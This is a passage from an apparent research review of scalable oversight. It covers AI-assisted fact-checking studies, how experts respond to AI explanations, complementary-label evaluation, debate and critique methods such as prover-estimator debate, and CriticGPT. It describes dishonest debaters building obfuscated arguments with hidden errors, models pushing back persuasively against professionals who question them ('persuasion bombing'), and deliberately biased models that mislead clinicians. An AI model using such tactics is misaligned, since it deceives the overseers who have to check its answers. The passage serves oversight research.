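The researchers then asked whether the fact-checker could help people with these 280 sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than people were. They formed ten groups of about 72 people each. One had no AI help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. These three results show the main pattern:

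| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 percent is calculated from the other figures in its row. Jain and colleagues report that this group did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

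Showing people only the evidence the AI quoted helped them when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. They had to draw their own conclusions because they never saw the verdict, and the quotations could be useful even when the AI had misread them. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right, but it also made them less accurate when the AI was wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit.

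Among the other combinations, search results without the selected quotations made no significant difference. People also overrelied when they saw a verdict with a confidence score, but a verdict alone caused no statistically significant drop in accuracy.

All forms of help made people slower, including the quotations. A drawn path reduces the effort of checking a maze, whereas the quotations seem to have raised the chance that someone who made the effort would reach the right answer.

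One group saw two complete outputs from the fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This kept people from overrelying on the fact-checker, but their overall accuracy was 64.9 percent, slightly though not significantly below that of people with no help. Jain and colleagues had not trained the fact-checker to argue for both sides, and this display contained twice as much text as the next longest. They think many people may have ignored it.

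### Practice and pay

In a larger follow-up, Jain and colleagues gave the quoted evidence to 264 people and again used the majority vote on the 280 uncertain sentences. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest, these votes were 91.3 percent accurate, 3.6 points above the AI alone and two points above the arrangement with unaided people. An unaided person working alone would also have done worse.

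Some of those two points probably came from practice, because the follow-up was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, while the unaided ratings came from the first round. In a later round, when the workers had more experience, their unaided accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Combining the AI's verdicts with unaided votes then gave 90.3 percent accuracy, and combining them with evidence-assisted votes gave 90.5 percent, so the evidence added only 0.2 points.

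Once workers had practice, the most complete display made them less accurate on the 280 uncertain sentences. They were right 74.1 percent of the time without help, but only 70.0 percent of the time when they saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. Practice may have taught them to find good sources themselves. The quotations would then add little, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them. Researchers who test a form of assistance on beginners therefore can't assume it will help the same people a few months later.

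The arrangement also leaves many errors unseen. The AI's accuracy implies that it misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. People checked 280 sentences, which included about 111 of these errors. The other 125 or so were in sentences where the AI's confidence was above the cutoff, so no person would check them. Jain and colleagues note that the method depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. They also chose the cutoff and measured the result on the same sentences, so the cutoff might work less well on new ones.

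In the maze experiments, a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Jain and colleagues also used a financial incentive, doubling the hourly pay of workers who reached 80 percent accuracy. Unaided workers' accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged rose from 61.4 to 67.1 percent, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did worse on those sentences than people who had no help. A bonus can get someone to trace a path through a maze, which is enough to expose the error, but a person who reads a mistaken argument carefully may still find it convincing.

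### Passages compared with explanations

Two studies from 2026 more directly compared giving checkers source material with giving them written explanations. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 online workers to check details that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had replaced about 30 percent of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third saw only an explanation written by an AI model.

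Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, at 85.7, 83.1 and 80.8 percent. But the groups made very different mistakes, as a calculation from their accuracy and the share of answers they accepted shows:

| What people could consult | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 33 seconds |
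| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 seconds |

People who read explanations accepted almost every answer, so their overall accuracy was reasonable only because most of the answers were right. The passages saved time without increasing overreliance, but people who read them rejected more correct answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that these readers may have rejected an answer when the passages did not contain enough information to confirm it.

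In a further exploratory analysis, the differences were greatest for lists and summaries. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had reduced attacks on nests from 53 to 22 percent, while the false version included a 35 percent rise in breeding success. Someone with the article can find the real figures, but someone with only an explanation has to rely on it. For simple details such as a study's location, all three groups were about equally accurate.

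The explanations in this experiment were particularly likely to mislead. The researchers instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes pointed out errors anyway. The study is therefore a good test of how people respond to a persuasive argument with no source, but a poor guide to how they respond to explanations meant to be accurate.

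In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could open with a click. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. Some participants also read an explanation of the verdict, some read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and the rest had no explanation. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

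The explanations made no significant difference to how often participants followed the AI. When its verdict was wrong, participants followed it 32 percent of the time with the explanation of certainty, 39 percent with the explanation of the verdict and 36 percent with neither. They reported relying on the evidence in about two-thirds of their decisions, more than on any other source. Some said they noticed errors by comparing the explanation with the documents.

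This result is more favorable to explanations than Jain and colleagues' result, even though both studies gave people access to quoted sources. The designs differ in at least two ways that could explain this. Warren's participants all saw a verdict and a certainty score, so the study measured only what an explanation added to them, while Jain's comparison group saw no AI output at all. Warren's participants could also ask for more research whenever they had doubts, whereas Jain's usually had to settle on a rating.

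Participants were still less likely to open all the evidence when they had an explanation. Without one, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the groups given an explanation. This did no visible harm with eight short cases, but with longer documents, people who rely on a summary might miss the passage that contradicts it. Warren and colleagues also warn that a system could mislead people by selecting evidence or quoting it out of context.

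### Facts that someone can look up

These studies support a narrower version of the maze finding. People who know little about a subject can still use material they can compare with an answer themselves, such as a quotation or a passage. A summary that argues for an answer doesn't reliably help them, and it can make wrong answers harder to catch. Warren's results suggest that this risk is smaller when the sources are easy to open, but Jain's results show that having the sources on the same screen is not always enough.

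People may also be able to use a source without knowing whether to trust it. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to judge the documents by their language, format and use of numbers. Some treated statistics as a sign of reliability. Checking a path drawn through a maze requires no such judgment, because people can see where the walls are.

Checking a factual claim is harder than checking a route through a maze, but easier than checking answers to the problems that worry AI safety researchers most. The answer isn't visible on the screen, but an ordinary reader can usually find it elsewhere and understand it. In most of these experiments, people lacked information that a quotation could supply. The legal and medical questions were harder partly because people also had to apply what they found. For a new proposal in AI safety research, there may be no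 source to quote that shows whether it will work.

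## Do experts make better use of explanations?

When no source shows whether a proposal will work, organizations usually ask experts to judge it. In experiments, however, explanations have not reliably helped professionals catch an AI system's mistakes, and written reasons have sometimes made them more likely to accept bad advice. This is true even though experts should have an advantage over lay checkers, because they know what sound reasoning in their field looks like and can apply facts that a lay person could only look up.

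### Judging proposals with help from GPT-4

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in the first round of the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real entries and decided which were good enough to go forward. The study counted 72 of them as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 were community screeners.

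Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI help, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and that recommendation with written reasons. Some of the criteria were objective, while others called for an opinion.

Seeing GPT-4's reasons made no significant difference to whether screeners followed its recommendation to pass an entry or to fail it on objective grounds. When the recommendation rested on subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw reasons. The reasons therefore had the most influence when screeners had the least to check them against. Experts and community screeners responded similarly, but "expert" here means someone connected with the platform, who may know its standards well without knowing much about the medicine behind a particular entry.

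Following the AI more often helps if its advice is good. A later account of the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), examines the quality of 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners with AI help did better than those without it, but adding reasons to the recommendations did not improve their decisions further. Screeners were more likely to go along with reasons that were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Reasons also appeared to lead people to reject promising but unconventional entries.

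The newest version of the study is less favorable to reasons. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with reasons did not. Reasons made screeners especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, so they turned down more entries that an independent panel of experts thought should advance. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against bad advice.

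Unlike the solution to a maze, the panel's opinion could be wrong, because nobody yet knows which of the health projects will work. A screener who saw a flaw that the panel missed would still be marked wrong.

Lane and colleagues also tracked screeners' mouse activity. Those who clicked more on the AI's advice to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they could see reasons. Reasons may give a motivated checker something to test when the relevant facts are available. But people who already disagreed with the advice may have clicked more to find support for their view.

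When professionals try to validate a model's output by questioning the model directly, it may push back and try to persuade them. The D^3 Institute at Harvard summarizes research on this behavior, called "persuasion bombing".

### Doctors and visibly bad reasons

Medical experiments have tested whether experts notice when an AI system gives a plainly bad reason. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants reviewed the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible.

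Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone and six with AI predictions. Three of those predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which color the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

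Clinicians working alone were right 73.0 percent of the time. The changes that Jabbour and colleagues report imply these accuracies with AI help:

| AI model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy much more than the standard model raised it, and heatmaps made no significant difference to that drop. The plausible range for their effect runs from lowering accuracy by 2.7 points to raising it by 7.2 points. Heatmaps could therefore have undone more than half of the drop, but the study gives no good reason to rely on them.

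Fok and Weld doubted that wrong answers would often come with obviously flawed reasons. In this experiment the flaw was obvious, at least to someone who could read a heatmap, but the explanations still didn't clearly help. Some clinicians may not have known what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 percent of participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, and that the researchers thought more training with explanations might help.

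Training wouldn't remove the more basic limit that a model can be right for a bad reason. An 80-year-old patient may well have pneumonia, even if the model inferred it from the patient's bones. The clinician still has to make the diagnosis to find out whether the model is right, so the heatmap doesn't save any of that work.

Many of these clinicians were general hospital staff, so specialists might have done better. A 2022 experiment tested 132 radiologists and 88 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays and then saw simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the image that supported the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

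When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 93 percent of the time with boxes and 85 percent with comparison images. When the advice was wrong, those figures fell to 24 and 26 percent. Overall, physicians were right about 76 percent of the time with boxes and about 71 percent with comparison images, compared with about 75 percent for someone who always accepted the advice. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

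One of the X-rays showed a dislocation where the collarbone meets the breastbone. When the AI named it, 160 of 165 physicians gave the correct diagnosis. When the AI suggested a different problem, only 12 of 53 did. Most physicians may have been able to recognize the dislocation once the AI pointed it out, or they may have just accepted its answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody gave a diagnosis without advice. Three-quarters of the participants were still in residency training, so the results may understate what experienced specialists can do.

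A small study of neurosurgeons had more encouraging results for AI advice, but not for explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review published in 2026, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with AI predictions, and finally with a map of the image features behind each prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the predictions. Adding the maps raised it to 88.5 percent, but this increase was not significant and could have come from looking at the scans again.

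The wider record is mixed, so developers can't assume that explanations will help experts. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another review from 2026, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. In a couple of studies, explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, as good explanations should.

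### More skepticism without more accuracy

Experts may also err in the other direction by overruling good advice. *AI Knows Best* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online workers. After brief training, participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively after a mathematics problem, for example by acknowledging effort instead of natural ability. GPT-4 labeled each response as effective or ineffective, and the researchers selected the cases so that 80 percent of its labels were right.

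These are the results when participants saw only GPT-4's labels. The share of correct labels accepted is a calculation from the other figures:

| | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI help | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct labels accepted | 79% | 87% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 66% | 76% |
| Accuracy with labels | 70.3% | 74.2% |

The tutors rejected more of GPT-4's mistakes than the online workers did, but they also rejected more of its correct labels. Out of every 100 labels, the tutors corrected about 7 wrong ones and changed about 17 correct ones to wrong answers. The online workers corrected about 5 and changed about 11 to wrong answers, so their final answers were more accurate. The difference in accuracy was not significant with labels alone, but it was significant when averaged across all conditions.

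Written reasons made both groups more likely to accept wrong labels, and among tutors the share accepted rose from 66 to 75 percent. Highlighting the relevant words had no significant effect on overreliance. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both made people slower.

The tutors, whose average age was 22, did no better than the online workers when neither group had help, so the experiment is a weak test of expertise. It does show what can happen when people become more willing to overrule an AI system without becoming better at the task.

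### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

In most of these experiments, the AI was at best moderately more accurate than the professionals. Chess programs, by contrast, are far stronger than any human player. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether top players could learn ideas that AlphaZero uses but people generally don't.

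The researchers began by searching for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes when it analyzes a position. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with weaker sequences it had considered. They then looked for a pattern, represented by a vector *v*, that was at least as strong throughout the preferred sequence. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's internal values at the same point in the preferred and weaker sequences, the condition is

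*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Among the vectors that met the conditions, the method favored those with few nonzero entries, which was meant to isolate a single idea.

Many patterns found this way are useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers filtered them. They looked for concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero didn't yet know but could learn from examples. A concept qualified only if the weaker version chose the same move as the full version on less than 20 percent of the positions that illustrated it. This requirement alone removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers then discarded concepts that they could reconstruct about as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

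Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They first attempted 12 or 16 puzzles alone. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for the same positions, without any written explanation or even a name for the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
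|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's moves and 47 percent afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept, since only four people took part. They also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions, so the players may have improved because they learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers did make such a comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, and examples of a concept helped it more than randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games. This suggests that the examples contain something specific to learn, but it can't show that the grandmasters learned it.

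The study is good evidence that experts can sometimes learn from a system more capable than they are, but not that they can catch its errors. A player solved a puzzle by choosing AlphaZero's move, so improvement meant agreeing with AlphaZero more often. If AlphaZero had been wrong in some positions, players would have scored higher by learning to repeat its mistakes.

One puzzle shows why catching such errors would be hard. The grandmaster chose a natural move that developed a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn near the king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This made it possible to give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. The trade leaves White better if the pawn has advanced, but losing if the pawn is still on its original square.

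Experienced players know that giving up a queen for less valuable pieces is usually a mistake, so here they would reject a correct answer. But someone who has learned from AlphaZero that such sacrifices can work might accept one in a position where it loses. To tell the two positions apart, the player has to calculate the consequences, which AlphaZero does better than the player.

After seeing the solutions, the grandmasters called some of the ideas clever and hard to spot. They could apparently follow plans they hadn't found, which fits the idea that checking a plan takes less skill than producing it. A direct test would mix AlphaZero's plans with plausible losing ones and ask players to tell them apart, before and after the teaching. The teaching might improve their judgment, or it might only make them more tolerant of odd moves.

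Even a teachable concept may be hard to describe. The researchers wrote their own descriptions of some of the concepts and warn that these may be incomplete. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect familiar ideas, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy in the model's early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper layers. An explanation in familiar chess terms might therefore leave out much of what makes the model strong. However, the lower accuracy doesn't show that the deeper layers contain better concepts than human ones.

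### Ruling out wrong answers

An expert who can't find or confirm the right answer may still know that a particular answer is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes using this knowledge on questions that cross several fields. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to rule out heart disease.

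The method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option falls in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the option in that person's field is correct. A yes gives the researchers the right answer, while a no rules out one option. Yin and colleagues call a ruled-out option a complementary label.

Suppose each question has *K* options. When the AI system is right, it never picks an option that a specialist has correctly ruled out. When it is wrong, it picks the ruled-out option with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. If *w* is the share of these questions on which the system picks the ruled-out option, its accuracy *a* is therefore

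*a* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*w*

For example, suppose specialists don't know the correct answers to 300 four-option questions but can rule out one option on each. If the system picks the ruled-out option on 20 questions, those 20 should be about a third of its mistakes, so it probably made about 60 in total and was right 80 percent of the time.

To estimate accuracy as precisely with complementary labels as with known right answers, researchers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*a* times as many questions, where *K* is the number of options and *a* is the accuracy. At 80 percent accuracy, that is 3.5 times as many with four options and 11 times as many with ten. Yin and colleagues also show how to combine complementary labels with whatever right answers are available.

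The method was tested on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial questions. It was also used to improve AI systems. A program searched for better ways to organize AI agents, and the method scored each design by its estimated accuracy. The designs improved, so these estimates can guide development even though each label carries little information.

However, like a track record of forecasts, the method shows how often a system is wrong without identifying most of its mistakes. In the example, the specialists expose 20 wrong answers and miss about 40 others. Asking more specialists about the same question would expose more mistakes, and ruling out every wrong option would reveal the right one.

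The method also depends heavily on specialists being right. Suppose a system is 95 percent accurate on questions with four options, and 2 percent of the options that specialists rule out are actually correct. The system will pick a ruled-out option on about 3.5 percent of the questions, and more than half of these apparent mistakes will be correct answers. The formula will then give an accuracy of about 89 percent instead of 95. The better the system, the more the specialists' errors distort the result. If the system recognizes a rare form of heart disease that cardiologists don't know about, they will rule out the correct answer.

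Many important questions don't come with a list of options, and an error may lie in how a system combines facts from several fields. Radiologists faced a version of this problem in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 user study of AI used to stage cancer, which means assessing how far it has spread. One kind of explanation helped them catch local errors because they could check individual lesions, but it didn't let them evaluate how the system had combined its findings into a stage. They most trusted the explanation that best matched their clinical reasoning.

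Experts are most useful when they can divide an answer into parts that at least one of them understands. They can then recognize an invalid step or rule out an option, even if they couldn't have produced the whole answer. They have less of an advantage when each part is plausible and the mistake is in how the parts fit together. When a step breaks the usual rules of a field, experts may not be able to tell from their expertise alone whether the system made a mistake or found something they missed.

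## Do opposing arguments and critiques make hard answers checkable?

An expert who understands every part of an answer can still miss a mistake in how the parts fit together. A second AI system could search for the mistake and point to it, so the expert only has to judge one objection. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method based on this idea.

### From a large question to a small one

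In a debate, two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which system wins. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. Developers train the systems on these verdicts. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one system has written a large change to a company's software, and its opponent says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step. The opponent replies that one step relies on a library that doesn't behave as the first system assumes. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent answers that the company runs a different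 version. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

The same narrowing works for a question about numbers. Suppose two systems disagree about how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). The judge can quickly test whether any one number is prime, but can't test them all. One system states a total and gives counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of the counts must be wrong. The opponent picks a wrong count, the first system splits that half in two, and they continue. After 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number, so the judge needs only 40 additions and one primality test.

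Debate could also help with claims that a drawn path can't prove, such as the claim that one exit of a maze is the nearest. An opponent who knows a shorter route to another exit can draw it, and the judge only has to compare two lengths. If the opponent draws nothing, the judge has a reason to accept the claim only if the opponent would probably have found any shorter route and wanted to show it.

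In theory, debate greatly extends what a fast checker can verify. A fast checker who receives certificates can confirm "yes" answers to NP problems. Irving and colleagues show that a fast judge of a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge has to inspect very little of the debate, because the number of points to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

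Perfect players have unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't. Irving and colleagues' hopes for debate therefore depend on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this is true. In their first test, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a weak image classifier. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

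### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent has no practical way to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The simplest illustration uses a large number *N* that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that *N* is prime, divides the possible factors up to the square root of *N* into ten ranges, and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that *N* is not prime, so both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false. But the opponent would have to factor *N* to find out which one, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. An opponent who picks a range at random will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

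Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a real judge, but they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied. At each step, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and would probably be true if the answer were right, but has only about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After several steps, the debater has probably included enough false claims to support the wrong answer.

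The judge can't dismiss every long argument in which the opponent suspects an error but can't find it, because honest arguments can also be long, and a dishonest opponent can always say there must be an error somewhere. Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss it 98 percent of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve this with prover-estimator debate, which changes what the opponent has to do. One system (the prover) breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other (the estimator) only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and labels its probability as too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover scores points for correctly predicting the estimator's errors, and later rounds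 count more.

In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true while ruling out that all ten are true. The prover can't identify the false claim either, so whichever one it picks is probably true, and the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The dishonest prover therefore gains almost nothing.

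An honest prover can still lose if its argument is too delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, which they measure with a number *ρ*. If each supporting claim has a probability of at most *ε* of switching between true and false, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most *ρε*. They give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the published studies. Even if a sixth of all the studies were badly flawed, half would still support the drug, and *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are. By contrast, *ρ* is 100 for an argument that needs all 100 of its steps, because an error in any step ruins the conclusion. The method takes much less work than checking the whole argument only when *ρ* is far smaller than the number of supporting claims.

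The guarantee therefore protects the overseer from false arguments, but it also means rejecting some true ones. It suits questions with many independent pieces of evidence better than questions that need long chains of reasoning. In July 2026, the researchers published a revision correcting the original main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), admired the mathematics but did not think the method solved the original physics examples. It remains unclear how often true answers to hard questions have stable arguments.

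### Debates about stories the judges had not read

The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about long stories. Reading one argument for each side didn't make judges more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counterarguments. Judges who read the arguments were right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

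All the judges in the second experiment could consult the story for a limited time and saw the excerpts the writers had chosen as evidence. The experiment therefore tested only what the arguments added to the evidence. Parrish and colleagues had already found that the excerpts themselves helped.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judges couldn't open the story. They saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters were members of New York University's debate team. For comparison, other sessions used a single adviser, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used a similar design with AI debaters, and also measured how well judges did with no help. These are the judges' accuracies:

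| Experiment | No arguments | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers, story available for a limited time (2022) | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Human debaters, hidden story (2023) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 debaters, hidden story (2023) | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, hidden story (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The verified quotations are evidence that is easy to verify, like the pixels in the digit experiment. But quotations alone don't explain why debate did better than consultancy. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8 percent of the story and human debaters only 3.5 percent, yet the consultants' judges were less accurate. In a debate, the opponent can answer a misleading quotation by quoting the passage that contradicts it. In 52 percent of the mistaken judgments with human consultants, the judge had failed to get the key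 evidence from a dishonest consultant.

The comparison with consultants somewhat favors debate. An ordinary AI assistant is wrong less than half the time, so a person who accepted all its answers might do better than the judges did with a consultant. The 2023 researchers also added the consultancy sessions partway through the project, and the set of debaters changed over time, so the debate and consultancy sessions differed in other ways too.

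In the 2024 experiment, the researchers also made the AI debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model judged most persuasive. AI judges then became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a consultant. The debate result is encouraging because training on human approval would also favor persuasive arguments. But choosing the best of 16 arguments optimizes for persuasion much less than months of training would, and it may not uncover the most effective dishonest strategies.

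The judges in these experiments lacked information about stories they were capable of understanding, and a few sentences were often enough to supply it. Verified quotations from a proof they couldn't follow would have helped them much less.

### Debates with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues found little or no such gain when AI judges had all the material. More recently, researchers have also tried to test differences in ability, but in most of their experiments, some of the gap still comes from missing facts.

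In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and human judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. The judges chose the right statement 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. With a consultant, their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A debate that confused them into guessing would also have raised their accuracy. The reported percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too few to distinguish 57.6 percent reliably from guessing. The groups also started at different levels, which makes the comparison with consultancy harder to interpret.

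Judges' confidence was more useful. Carro and colleagues combined the debate group with people who later discussed the debates in groups, and found that judgments made with at least 75 percent confidence were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for all judgments. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest elsewhere.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. When the researchers gave them no particular beliefs beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. This matters because developers can't pay people to judge every debate and will probably leave many to AI judges.

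Debaters may also agree on the facts but disagree about how to interpret them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue over who committed the crime in detective stories. The 369 judges hadn't read the stories, but the debaters had to stick to the stories' facts. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use a device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right.

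The researchers had first tested the devices on six AI judges and kept only those that swayed at least one, so the figure doesn't show how much ordinary debates mislead people. It does show that style still has an effect when an opponent can reply. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their decisions were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Perhaps physical evidence gave them something more definite to check, though the better judges may have been more likely to mention it.

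### Critiques of computer code

A developer can use part of the debate method by having one AI system write an answer and another point out its flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code written by ChatGPT. To create reliable training examples, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors rated each critique partly by whether it identified the inserted bug.

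In one case, a user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reader can confirm this with one example, since "/safedir-private" begins with the same characters but is a different folder. This check takes almost no knowledge of security, although finding the flaw takes some.

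CriticGPT caught many more of the deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. Contractors also preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 percent of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. But it reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial issues much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims identified more real bugs but also contained more false claims, so the developers had to choose a balance between the two.

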